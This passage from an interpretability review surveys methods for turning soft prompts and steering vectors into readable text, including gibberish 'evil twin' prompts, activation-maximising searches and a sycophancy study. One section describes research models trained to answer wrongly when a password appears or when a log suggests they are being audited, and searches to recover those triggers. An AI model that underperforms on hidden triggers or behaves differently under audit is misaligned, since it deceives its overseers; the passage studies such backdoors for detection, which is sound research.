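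The image experiments by Wen and colleagues are closer to inverting a steering vector, because the target is a vector that no text produced. They used CLIP, a pair of networks that map pictures and captions into the same space. PEZ searched for eight tokens whose vector points in the same direction as a picture's vector, and an image generator then drew new pictures from those tokens. These resembled the originals about as much as pictures from a specialised tool that used up to 77 tokens. This is encouraging, but CLIP's developers trained it to put pictures near their captions, and nobody trains a language model to put steered activations near those of a prompt.

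Wen and colleagues call the resulting prompts human-readable but also describe them as a mix of real words and gibberish. The string for a picture of a campfire under the stars included "milkyway" and "campfire". One for a style of painting began "resonvillains stargazing illustration tutorials". A person can often guess the subject from such a string, but not what the remaining tokens contribute. One of the prompts for sorting news was "Brian blog", which is readable but doesn't describe the task.

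A penalty for unlikely text doesn't reliably fix this. Patel and colleagues added one to a different search method. The method had found "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" as a prompt for judging film reviews. With the penalty, it found "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", and accuracy fell from 81% to 71%.

### Having the model describe its own soft prompt

Nearest-word decoding uses only the embedding table. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) presents InSPEcT, a method that also uses the rest of the model. InSPEcT runs the model on the soft prompt and saves the activations at one layer. It then runs the model on a second prompt, which lists a few task descriptions and ends in a row of placeholders ("x x x x"), and replaces the placeholders' activations at a chosen layer with the saved ones. The model continues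 the list, ideally with a description of the soft prompt's task.

For a soft prompt that sorts news, one output was "Sports? Technology? Business? World?", which names all four categories. Descriptions generally improved as the soft prompts became more accurate. InSPEcT also revealed shortcuts. Ramati and colleagues trained soft prompts on a dataset in which certain words give away the answer, then asked for the features used in classification. When the output included one of these words, the model's predictions tended to favor the answer associated with it.

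This gets around the rounding problem, because the saved activations depend on the exact vectors. But the generated description may be false. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) applied InSPEcT to a soft prompt that sorts sentences by musical instrument. InSPEcT returned "Identify the author of a given text: Shakespeare or Marlowe". That is almost word for word one of the example tasks that Ramati and colleagues wrote for the second prompt, so the model probably copied it. The results also depend heavily on which two layers are used. Kongsomjit and colleagues searched 1,024 combinations for the one whose outputs best matched known descriptions, which requires some prompts whose meaning is already known.

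They instead trained a copy of the model to translate soft prompts into instructions, using hundreds of tasks with known descriptions. For the instrument prompt, a version trained on classification tasks listed all five instruments, plus a few extra. When used as prompts on new tasks, the translations kept about 32% of the soft prompts' performance, against 13% for InSPEcT. The translations performed almost as well as the original human-written instructions, so most of the loss comes from replacing a soft prompt with any ordinary description of the task.

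Some translations were fluent but wrong. For example, the translator turned a soft prompt for grading film reviews into an instruction to detect invitations and requests for retweets. The translator also doesn't learn to describe how to solve a task, because its training descriptions cover only what the task is. A similar translator for steering vectors might recover "answer in German" but miss the vector's side effects.

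Another way to read a soft prompt is to ask the model to write it out as text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) does this with the soft prompt in the same position as in training. This often works, but the model may instead answer "You are a helpful assistant" or repeat the request. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained soft prompts of one to three vectors to help a model find objects in specialised images, then had the model describe what it was detecting in each training image. A summary of these descriptions, used as an ordinary prompt, worked as well as the best prompt-search method in the comparison.

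These experiments mostly used soft prompts from ordinary training. A harder test would be to elicit a description of one of the deliberately misleading prompts from 2021 and see which task the description names. Until someone does that, elicited descriptions only partly answer the waywardness objection. They use the information that rounding discards, but each one still needs checking.

### Putting the description back into the prompt

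In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested descriptions by using them as instructions. For each property, such as short or flattering answers, they trained one new word for Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, by optimising the word's embedding in requests of the form "Give me a ___ answer". They asked Gemma a series of questions about the word, and a stronger model condensed the replies into one instruction. They then replaced the new word with that instruction and measured the property again.

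Across seven properties, the learned words closed an average of 92% of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples, and the instructions closed 83%. The results for individual instructions varied widely. For a word that made Gemma use "like" more often, the instruction closed only 32% of the gap. For wrong answers, the instruction reached 127%, more than the learned word itself, partly by asking for random words and strings of characters. An instruction can therefore pass this test without having quite the same effect as the learned word.

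Descriptions do much worse on a stricter measure, which is how well they reproduce a soft prompt's effect on next-token probabilities. Zhang and colleagues studied a soft prompt that makes a 20-billion-parameter model imitate a version with further training in mathematics. The soft prompt closed 86.8% of the gap between the two models' next-token probabilities. The main visible change was that the model questioned its intermediate results more often, starting sentences with "But" or "Check" where it used to write "Thus". An instruction to question and check each intermediate result before moving on closed 2.1% of the gap. They tried only a few instructions, and a search might find a better one. But a description can be right about the main effect and still omit nearly all the other changes the vectors make to the model's probabilities.

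Conversely, a word can produce the intended behavior even when hardly anyone would guess so from its meaning. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of a word they had trained to produce one-sentence answers, and one of the suggestions was "lack". When they asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4.

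## Unreadable strings that do the work of ordinary prompts

The word "lack" got shorter answers out of Gemma. Token search can also replace a whole readable prompt with a string of fragments that nobody understands, and the model still gives much the same answers. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) named these strings "evil twins" in *Prompts have evil twins*. They are a good test of what an unreadable search result means, because we already have a readable prompt with exactly the right effect.

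### Finding a string that makes the same answers likely

After any prompt, a model could write many different answers, each with some probability. Melamed and colleagues compare two prompts by comparing these probabilities. If p* is the original prompt, p is a candidate string and P(d | p) is the probability that the model writes answer d after p, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(p* ‖ p) = E[log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p)]

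where E is the average over answers that the model writes after the original prompt. The divergence is zero only if both prompts give every answer the same probability.

Suppose we care only about the language of the answer, and the original prompt produces German with probability 0.9. A string that produces German with probability 0.8 scores

0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.037

Scores are in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give. A string at 0.5 scores about 0.37, ten times worse than the string at 0.8. A string at 0.99 scores 0.14, also worse than the string at 0.8, because it almost rules out the other languages that the original sometimes produces. The best string under this measure is the one that matches the original, even if another string would produce more German.

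Nobody can average over all possible answers, so Melamed and colleagues sample answers d₁ … dₙ from the original prompt and average over those. The first term in the divergence doesn't depend on p, so the search can ignore it. That leaves

p = arg max Σᵢ log P(dᵢ | p)

which is the string that makes the sampled answers most likely. The search needs only the answers, and never looks at the prompt that produced them. They could just as well come from a steered model, and the search would then be looking for a behavioural inverse of the steering vector.

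### One hundred prompts and their twins

Melamed and colleagues tried this on 100 instructions from a public dataset, using Vicuna-7B, a chat model from 2023. They sampled 100 answers to each instruction and searched for prompts with Greedy Coordinate Gradient. To get readable prompts for comparison, they showed GPT-4 the answers and asked it for prompts that could have produced them. Some searches started from arbitrary tokens and others from one of GPT-4's suggestions. The table gives two examples, with the divergence from the original in brackets.

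| Original | GPT-4's guess | Evil twin |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the star formation process. | What leads to the creation of new stars? (16.3) | Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect (4.4) |
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | How can I aerate soil in my garden? (19.4) | Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno (3.7) |

These scores are much larger than in the German example because they cover whole answers. A score of 4.4 means that a typical answer is about 80 times less likely after the twin than after the original. For an answer of 100 tokens, that is a difference of only 4.5% per token, compared with 18% for GPT-4's guess about stars.

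The twins are less impressive given the weakness of the guesses they beat. GPT-4's guess about soil leaves out the number of ways, whereas the twin contains "két", Hungarian for "two". A more complete readable guess would have scored better. Across the 100 instructions, searches from arbitrary tokens did about as well as GPT-4, winning 54% of the comparisons. Searches that started from a GPT-4 suggestion beat GPT-4's guesses 92% of the time. Some searches failed. For "I started eating healthier", which isn't really an instruction, the search from a GPT-4 suggestion ended at 23.9.

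Melamed and colleagues also tried to get more readable strings by adding a fluency penalty to the loss. The resulting strings had fewer strange characters but still weren't sentences, and on 70% of the instructions they matched the original less well than the unpenalised strings did. One search started from "Explain the difference between active listening and regular listening", which scored 5.1, and ended at "fersдро outline between active listening and regular listening", which scored slightly better at 3.7 (lower is better).

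Another variant removed nearly half of the vocabulary, keeping only tokens that occur in English text. This made no significant difference to how well the strings matched the originals, so the foreign fragments in the other twins were unnecessary. However, the English-only strings were hardly more readable.

The twins often work on other models too. Melamed and colleagues gave the 100 strings from Vicuna to several other chat models and had GPT-4 grade whether each response answered the original instruction. Vicuna's own responses got the top grade on 71 strings, Gemini Pro's on 75, GPT-4's on 62 and Claude 3 Haiku's on 36. All the strings began as GPT-4 suggestions, and many kept phrases like "aerate soil", so a capable model could often infer the request.

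Strings that started from arbitrary tokens transferred less evenly. Among the Pythia models, strings found on the smallest model scored 13.3 on that model and 28.5 on one about 100 times larger. Strings found on the larger model scored 19.7 on that model and 18.0 on the smallest.

### Which tokens matter

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, analyzed such strings token by token, using a different criterion for a twin. They had Pythia-6.9B continue fragments of Wikipedia sentences, always picking the most likely next token, and then searched for 10-token strings that produced exactly the same continuations, which averaged about eight tokens. They kept the 208 cases where the search succeeded.

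*Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) showed that gibberish prompts can make a model produce longer texts word for word. One such prompt made Vicuna-7B write a complete sentence about the footballer Marouane Chamakh, though the only obvious hints in the prompt were "Wikipedia" and "Ball".

Rakotonirina and colleagues first deleted tokens from the strings as long as the continuation stayed the same. They could shorten 73% of the strings, by 2.6 tokens on average. Nearly half of the deleted tokens were non-linguistic items such as digits, punctuation and bits of code, compared with a quarter of the tokens that remained. The search has to fill all ten token positions, so some of the gibberish is probably padding.

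They then replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in turn. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. The number of substitutes varied widely, with a median of 15 and a mean of 303. Tokens with few substitutes behave like keywords, and their substitutes tend to be related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran". Tokens with hundreds of substitutes are fillers, meaning that the prompt needs a token in that position but it hardly matters which one.

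The last token matters most. Rakotonirina and colleagues could almost never delete or replace it without ruining the result. It usually leads naturally into the continuation. For example, a person can see roughly why one string makes the model write "attack the body's own tissues". The string begins with "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and, after some unreadable text, ends in "they".

Some replacements change the continuation in a sensible way. When "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix" in one string, the model wrote about the largest city in Canada instead of Arizona. But this is only a tendency. Among replacements that changed a single word of the continuation, the new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old word in 59% of cases, while the token it replaced was closer to the new word in 48%.

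Token order in these strings also matters. Shuffling all the tokens except the last reduced the overlap with the original continuation to 0.06, where 1 is a perfect match.

Four of the researchers also labelled the tokens as important or unimportant. The tokens they labelled important had a median of 2 substitutes, and the others had a median of 15. The researchers could see the continuation while labelling, so this shows that people can partly explain a string once they know its effect. Someone inverting a steering vector would want to learn the effect from the string, which is harder.

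These results seem to conflict with an earlier test by Melamed and colleagues, who replaced single tokens with a placeholder for unknown text. This generally changed the model's behaviour more for evil twins than for ordinary prompts, which suggests that even the strange tokens have an effect. Part of the explanation is that the placeholder is itself an odd token, and other replacements change the behaviour less. Their test also measures KL divergence, so unlike the later one, it counts changes in the probabilities that leave the most likely text the same.

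Ordinary prompts contain many unnecessary tokens too. Rakotonirina and colleagues applied the same deletion procedure to the original Wikipedia fragments and could remove 61% of the tokens on average without changing the continuation. The remaining text often looked like a telegram or an unstructured list.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, found a similar pattern in 17 models of up to 3 billion parameters. In both twins and ordinary prompts, one token usually has far more influence than the rest, and it is often a punctuation mark at the end. They also trained a small model on children's stories with whole words as tokens, so its twins contained no word fragments. The twin of "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass" still starts "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles", so splitting words into fragments isn't what makes these strings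 unreadable. The twins also use words that are rarer in the training data than those in the originals.

### Different routes to similar answers

In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) recorded which feedforward units different kinds of prompts activated in two small models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b. For each task, such as naming the continent a place belongs to, they used hand-written prompts, five-token strings from AutoPrompt and soft prompts.

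On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap between two prompts ranged from 33 to 66 when they were of the same kind and from 13 to 26 when they were of different kinds. The units typical of hand-written prompts responded mostly to ordinary words, while many of those typical of machine-made prompts responded to code, symbols and punctuation. In the larger model, however, the units for AutoPrompt strings responded to more regular words.

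Kervadec and colleagues suggest that the models have accidentally developed a separate pathway for unnatural input. However, OPT-1.3b gave the right answer 46% of the time with the AutoPrompt strings and 29% with the hand-written prompts, so some of the internal difference may reflect differences in the answers.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang found that a simple classifier could tell twins from their original prompts with high accuracy, using only a few numbers from the last token's activation. They also converted that activation into next-token probabilities at every layer and measured the divergence between twin and original. In instruction-tuned models, the divergence started low, rose in the middle layers and fell sharply in the last few.

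They then zeroed the activations that best separated the two kinds of prompt. If the gibberish twins depended on a special pathway, this should have hurt them more than the originals. In most layers, the effect differed little between the two. The activations clearly differ, but this result is evidence against a separate mechanism that only gibberish uses.

The difference in the middle layers matters for steering vectors because researchers often add them there. A string could be a behavioural inverse without being an approximate inverse, so a search that tries to match activations in those layers could reject a string that produces the behaviour the user wants.

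### How much meaning models get from the strings

A string might work because the model recovers the original meaning from it, or because it happens to trigger the right output. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested this by asking questions about the content. They took a short text, shuffled its words, added some exclamation marks, and then ran a token search for a string from which two models could reconstruct the original. A problem about someone collecting starfish became a mess that includes "algebra dinner! absolutely 7". They gave these strings to five other models, including GPT-4o, with questions in plain English:

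| Average accuracy on | Original text | Shuffled words | Unnatural string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about invented facts | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Simple arithmetic problems | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The search had never used these questions or these models, so the strings must carry much of the content. They also do much better than the shuffled text, even though that contains all the original words. Still, the strings keep many of those words, and when Duan and colleagues excluded those words, performance dropped significantly. The experiment shows that models can pick keywords out of noise and infer how they fit together, but it gives little sign of a private language with its own vocabulary.

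Duan and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 1,000 instructions in unnatural form, paired with normal answers. These models did about as well as models trained on the readable versions, winning 49.7% of head-to-head comparisons. Models trained on random tokens in place of the instructions did clearly worse.

Fluent prompts can also work in ways their meaning doesn't explain. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write system prompts about topics such as tone, ritual or persona, and rejected any that contained words related to the task. They kept the best-scoring prompts, had the model vary them, and repeated this for three rounds. With Qwen3.5-27B, the winning prompts averaged 73% over seven benchmarks, compared with 68% for an automatic method that openly optimised prompts for each task.

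Other prompts made models choose the first option or return even numbers, usually more reliably than a direct order did. Some of these prompts are more related to their effects than the paper's title suggests. Batorski and colleagues searched for the first-option prompts among texts about primacy, so an attentive reader might guess what those prompts do, which isn't true of the benchmark prompts.

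### Gibberish where a readable prompt exists

Every evil twin comes from a search that returned gibberish even though a readable prompt with a divergence of exactly zero existed. So when a search for the inverse of a steering vector returns gibberish, a readable prompt may still exist.

The search in the evil twins experiment sometimes ended at a readable prompt. One instruction asked for the meaning of "I see not the waves but the hand of God". GPT-4 suggested an ordinary paraphrase of the question, which scored 1.2, better than most of the twins. The search that started from this paraphrase found no improvement and returned it unchanged.

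Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, show that a different search can find readable text where token search returns gibberish. They gave a small Llama model an answer, such as "Roger Federer", and looked for a question that leads to it. They argue that the usual objective is ill-posed because too many strings make the answer likely. Their remedy is to ask which question is most probable given the answer. By Bayes' rule,

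P(q | a) ∝ P(a | q) P(q)

where a is the answer, q is the question and P(q) is the probability of the question as text.

Their search starts from a question written by a second model, which they trained to generate questions from answers. Each step proposes replacing, inserting or deleting one or two tokens, using tokens to which a language model assigns high probability in that position. The search then accepts or rejects the change at random, with better odds for changes that raise P(a | q) P(q). Because it can accept changes that lower this score, which Greedy Coordinate Gradient rarely does, it may get from one good sentence to another through worse ones.

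For Federer, ordinary token search returned a string beginning "lengULK->iggs". The new method returned "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page", which is clumsy but clearly about a tennis player. For 329 of 371 questions, a language model judged the new method's question and answer the most plausible pair. The answers were slightly less likely after the new method's questions than after the original ones.

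Results from Nando Tezoh and colleagues suggest that the missing P(q), to which they attribute the gibberish, is only part of the cause. When they added P(q) to the objective of Greedy Coordinate Gradient and started from random tokens, it still returned gibberish. When they started the same search from the backwards model's question, the results were far more fluent and close to those of the new method. The starting point and the way the search moves seem to matter at least as much as the objective.

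Their task is also easier than inverting a steering vector, because many different questions have "Roger Federer" as their answer and any of them will do. The evil twins all had a readable original, whereas nobody wrote a prompt that produces exactly the steered behaviour. These experiments show that a search can miss a readable prompt, but they can't show that a given vector has one.

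## Searching for fluent text that activates a chosen direction

The searches that produced the evil twins scored each string by the answers that followed it. A search can instead score a string by how strongly it activates a chosen direction inside the model, measured by how far the string's activation extends along that direction. If the direction is a steering vector, the string with the best score might show what the vector does.

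The idea comes from feature visualisation, or "dreaming", in image models. Researchers adjust a picture until it activates one unit of the network as strongly as possible, then look at the picture to see what the unit responds to. For text, they use gradient-guided token search instead. Without a fluency penalty, this search usually returns gibberish here too, though researchers disagree about whether the penalty helps the reader.

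### Many prompts at different levels of fluency

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, introduced Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). It looks for the prompt t that maximises

L_λ(t) = f(t) − λ C(t)

where f(t) is the activation along the chosen direction and C(t) is the average cross-entropy per token, which is low for fluent text. The weight λ sets the price of unlikely text. Suppose a swap would raise the activation by 2 and the cross-entropy by 1. With λ = 1 the swap is worth making, and with λ = 3 it isn't.

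The best λ varies from one direction to the next, so EPO doesn't settle on one. It keeps eight prompts, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10, and repeats these steps:

1. Make 32 copies of each prompt and change one token in each copy, choosing from the 512 replacements that the gradient rates highest.
2. Pool all 256 copies. For every λ, keep the copy with the highest L_λ, whichever prompt it came from.
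3. Every 30 rounds, draw a λ at random, keep only the best prompt for that λ, and rebuild the other seven from it.

The pooling lets a swap found at one level of fluency help at another, and the restarts help the search escape some dead ends. After 300 rounds, the search returns a trade-off curve of the highest activation found at each level of fluency, and the user can pick a prompt from any point on it.

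In one demonstration on Pythia-12B, f was the model's preference for "dog" as the next token. The search rejected any prompt that contained "dog" itself. Some points on the curve were:

| Prompt | Average cross-entropy | Probability of "dog" relative to the likeliest other token |
|---|---|---|
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a | 4.3 | 0.2 |
| animaux can range from those that can quickly rile your | 4.5 | 3 |
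| canine not running is shown by 1. >The | 5.3 | 25 |
| canine reading Bh triv … | 9.8 | 100 |

For comparison, 12-token passages from the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text, average 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1, so the first three prompts are within the normal range. The third is less fluent than the second but gives a reader a better clue, because it contains "canine".

Results also vary a lot between runs. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on one feedforward unit that responds strongly to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", and even to the misspelling "exmaple". The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Nearly all the prompts with activations above 5 contained such a phrase, but many unrelated prompts produced activations up to 5. A single run that peaked at 2.4 could therefore have been misleading about what the unit responds to.

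### Fluent text for random directions

A steering vector can point anywhere in activation space, so it matters whether EPO also works on directions nobody chose for their meaning. Thompson and colleagues drew 50 random 5,120-dimensional vectors at each of seven layers of Pythia-12B. For each vector, they compared EPO's best prompt with the best of 1,024 random token strings and the best passage from 100 million tokens of the Pile.

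EPO reached the highest activations when fluency didn't matter. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, passages from the Pile did slightly better than EPO's prompts, though the results were broadly similar. EPO could produce prompts about as fluent as ordinary text if it gave up roughly three times the standard deviation of activations among random strings. It had the most trouble in the middle layers, where researchers often add steering vectors.

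This result is encouraging for the search but makes its output harder to interpret. Random vectors have no intended meaning, yet there are fluent prompts that activate them about as strongly as the best passage in a large collection. So the fact that EPO finds a fluent sentence for a steering vector isn't evidence that the vector represents what the sentence is about. A fairer test would also run the search on random vectors and check whether the steering vector's prompt does something that their prompts don't.

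### Prompts for known features

Most later work has used directions whose meaning researchers know at least roughly. These usually come from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions respond to one recognisable thing, such as a punctuation mark, the French language or a refusal.

In *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization for SAE Feature Visualization*, Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024) applied EPO to such features in GPT-2 Small and an early Gemma model. The prompts mostly resembled the texts that activate the features in ordinary data. Sometimes they corrected a first impression. One feature had seemed to be about things being prohibited, but its prompts were mainly about meetings. EPO also failed in some cases. The strongest prompts for a "quite" feature often just repeated "quite", and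 a prompt for a feature that detects repeated tokens included the fragment "shenan", which didn't repeat. Shabalin and colleagues suspect the fragment appeared because the feature makes that token more likely as output.

In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) built a larger test with 205 feature directions from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They count only texts with an average cross-entropy between 3 and 9, because texts below that range are often repetitive and texts above it are often gibberish. The upper limit is generous, almost five standard deviations above the average in the Pile figures given earlier, although the two groups measured fluency with different models.

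They also developed two variants of EPO, both meant to make several changes at once where EPO can change only one token:

- EPO-Assist shows the current prompts to GPT-4o every 50 rounds and adds GPT-4o's variations to the pool.
- EPO-Inpainting stops every 15 rounds, freezes the quarter of the tokens with the highest activation plus a random selection of the others, and has a second language model fill in the rest. That model can use the text on both sides of a gap.

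For comparison, Graham and colleagues gave GPT-4o a description of each feature and the dataset texts that activate it most, then asked GPT-4o to write a text that would strongly activate the feature. The table shows the share of 102 Gemma features on which each search method beat GPT-4o or the strongest dataset texts. A text's "peak" score is its highest activation at any token, and its "average" score is its mean activation over all tokens.

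| Method | Beats GPT-4o, peak | Beats dataset texts, peak | Beats GPT-4o, average | Beats dataset texts, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 97% | 95% | 76% | 67% |
| EPO-Assist | 99% | 95% | 68% | 58% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 99% | 97% | 62% | 50% |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient | 82% | 69% | 81% | 75% |

On peak activation, EPO-Inpainting also beat plain EPO on 60% of the features and lost on 37%. GPT-4o did poorly partly because only 261 of its 612 texts fell inside the fluency window. Still, the search sometimes revealed what the descriptions missed. For one feature, the published description misled GPT-4o, while the search showed that the feature mostly responds to the digit "1".

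The average activation columns are more relevant to steering than the peak columns, because researchers usually add a steering vector at every token. In the average columns, the fluent methods lose much of their advantage, and EPO-Inpainting does no better than the dataset texts. A text can have a high peak because one word strongly activates the direction, even if its other tokens activate it only weakly.

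### Shortcuts and missing passwords

Another part of ContextBench involves editing stories. In one story, a politician proposes a healthcare plan that economists find either "rash" or "sound". The search may rewrite one sentence in the middle to make "rash" more likely. A person might write that the politician had ignored all expert advice. EPO produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache", which makes "rash" likely in the sense of a skin condition.

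Graham and colleagues checked 20 of EPO's stories by hand for such shortcuts. EPO had inserted the target word in eight, exploited a double meaning in one, and reversed a sentence's implication with a conjunction in another. EPO-Assist inserted the word in two and used neither of the other tricks. Graham and colleagues point out that a shortcut can be informative, for instance by showing that a feature responds to a word's spelling and not its meaning. But a shortcut would make a poor inverse prompt, because it might not work on the next query.

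They also trained models to answer science questions wrongly whenever a password appears in the prompt, and then searched for the password. EPO found the single-word password "flower" in 5.1% of attempts, but never found "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". The model's behaviour changes only when the password is complete, so a search that swaps one token at a time gets no signal when only part of the password is right.

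The search did much better with an internal target. One model answered wrongly when a system log suggested that someone was auditing it. EPO never recovered this trigger when its objective was to make wrong answers more likely. Graham and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on the model's activations to recognise the trigger, and used the classifier's direction as f. The resulting prompts were much closer to real audit logs and produced wrong answers almost every time.

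Fitting the classifier required examples of the trigger, so this method wouldn't help someone who doesn't know what to look for. People who build a steering vector do have examples. But the audit direction represents a kind of input that the model reacts to, so text that activates the direction also sets off the behaviour. Text that activates a vector built to change the model's output needn't produce that change.

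### Whether fluency helps the reader

The ADAPT study by Cardoso and colleagues, from February 2026, casts doubt on the fluency penalty. ADAPT builds prompts from likely continuations, then edits them by alternately using gradient-guided swaps and tokens to which the model assigns high probability. It keeps three groups of prompts separate so that they don't converge on the same solution. Across 486 feature directions from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT reached a higher activation than Greedy Coordinate Gradient on 70.4%, EPO on 78.6%, and BEAST, a search that only appends likely tokens, on 84.0%.

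In the same test, EPO lost to Greedy Coordinate Gradient on 63.2% of the features, although it won 92.4% of the comparisons on peak activation in ContextBench. The main difference is the fluency window, which excludes most of Greedy Coordinate Gradient's strings. Cardoso's group imposed no such limit when they compared activations. They also used Greedy Coordinate Gradient to optimise six separate prompts and reported the best, whereas EPO's prompts tend to end up as minor variations of each other.

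Cardoso and colleagues tested whether a fluency penalty could help the search by steering it away from dead ends full of gibberish. They added penalties of four sizes to Greedy Coordinate Gradient and ran it on 50 features, most of them hard to activate. Larger penalties lowered the activation across the whole set.

The other argument is that people understand fluent prompts better. Three raters, one of them an author of the paper, compared prompts for 60 features. For each feature, they saw an explanation, the dataset texts that activate it most, and three prompts, one from ADAPT and two from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (with and without a penalty). They rated each prompt from 1 (no pattern) to 5 (the feature's pattern was obvious). ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher, while the penalty made almost no difference.

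Activation was a better guide to the ratings. Among the unpenalised Greedy Coordinate Gradient prompts, those with stronger activation relative to the dataset texts tended to get higher ratings (r = 0.645). Nearly all the prompts that activated a feature more strongly than any dataset text were interpretable, even though the search did not reward fluency. This fits the EPO results for the "for example" unit, where only high activations reliably indicated the pattern.

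I would be cautious about how far this goes.

The correlation compares different features, and a feature that responds to a single word is probably both easy to activate and easy to recognise in a prompt. The raters had also seen the explanation beforehand, so they were recognising a known pattern rather than inferring one. ADAPT also applies a fluency penalty late in its search, so its success doesn't show that fluency should be ignored entirely.

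Graham and colleagues give three other reasons for wanting fluent text: it's more likely to turn up in real use, harder to spot as an attack, and, in their view, more revealing of the mechanism. The first two are good reasons if the aim is to find natural inputs that make a model misbehave, and the ADAPT ratings aren't evidence for or against them. The third is closer to what Cardoso's group tested. Graham and colleagues found that cross-entropy agrees very well with human ratings of fluency (ρ = 0.94), but the ADAPT raters judged whether a text showed what the feature responds to.

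Steering vectors may be harder to read than these features, because they can mix several concepts. Cardoso and colleagues tried activating two features at once. When the two were Marvel films and magnets, ADAPT found a prompt containing "Stark magnet", after the character Tony Stark. Other pairs were incompatible, for example when both features respond only to particular words and have to be active at the same token. Shabalin and colleagues tried to combine Wonder Woman with the legalisation of drugs, and had to make the fluency penalty very small to make any progress.

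### A large projection is not a matching activation

All these searches maximise a projection, which is a single number. An approximate inverse has to match the whole activation. Suppose a prompt shifts a query's activation by d. We can split d into a part of length c along the steering vector v and a remainder r at right angles to it. The squared distance from the target activation is then

‖d − αv‖² = (c − α‖v‖)² + ‖r‖²

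Maximising the projection makes c as large as possible, although its target value is α‖v‖. It also does nothing to keep r small, and in Pythia-12B r can vary in 5,119 dimensions. If the added vector has length 10 and a prompt shifts the activation by 10 along v and by 30 at right angles to it, the projection matches the target exactly, but the activation misses it by 30. An empty prompt would miss by only 10. A search can avoid this problem by matching the full target activations, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) does.

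Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, applied EPO to difference-of-means vectors. One vector represented sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion even when it's wrong. To reduce it, they searched for eight-token prompts whose activations point away from the vector. They attached each candidate to a batch of questions and measured the activation at the end of the combined text, which makes a prompt more likely to work on new questions.

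The table gives the share of sycophantic answers on two-option questions. At 50%, the model favours neither agreement nor disagreement.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 72.5% | 86.0% | 82.0% |
| Steering vector added to activations | 54.5% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| Prompt found with a random direction | 74.1% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Prompt found with the steering vector | 49.9% | 50.6% | 62.7% |

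A fluent result needs a control, which the random directions provide, and they show that the steering vector guided the search to something useful. But the prompts aren't inverses of the vector. In Qwen, adding the vector barely reduced sycophancy, while the prompt removed the preference for agreement entirely. The activations also differed, with the vector roughly tripling the number of sparse autoencoder features active at each token, from about 50 to more than 150, and the prompts causing a smaller increase.

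Most of the prompts don't describe the effect either. The one for Llama, "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher,", is fairly fluent but has no visible connection to flattery. Some prompts worked through a shortcut in the answer labels. The sycophantic answer was often labelled "A", so a stray "b" in the prompt could push the model towards the other option without making it more honest. Saini and colleagues acknowledge that their most effective prompts are often incoherent.

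They got more readable results by starting the search from a sentence written by a person. "It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully" left the error rate at 71%. The search changed it to "question. It is essential to correct misconceptions", which lowered the rate to 52%. The result is readable mainly because the starting sentence was. Apart from losing "respectfully", its meaning has hardly changed, so a reader can't tell why it works so much better.

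### Text that activates a direction and the effect of adding it

A prompt that clearly shows what activates a direction may not show what happens when someone adds that direction to the model's activations. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, compared the two for features in Gemma 2. For one feature in an early layer, the activating text predicts the effect quite well. The feature responds to the word "primary", and when they added it at high strength, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary".

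Adding a feature from a later layer made the model write about a girl's hair, but none of the tokens that activated the feature most were words for hair. The feature may respond to text that leads up to the word "hair". If so, a search for activating text would return such a lead-in, and a reader could easily mistake the lead-in's subject for the vector's effect.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 features in each layer on their link to the input and their effect on the output. Features in the first half of the model mostly reflected the words that activated them, and those in the last third mostly promoted particular words in the output. Few features did both. Both scores were low in the layers between, so text that activates a middle-layer feature may be a poor guide to the feature's effect on the output. Steering worked two to three times as well when they kept only features with a strong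 effect on the output.

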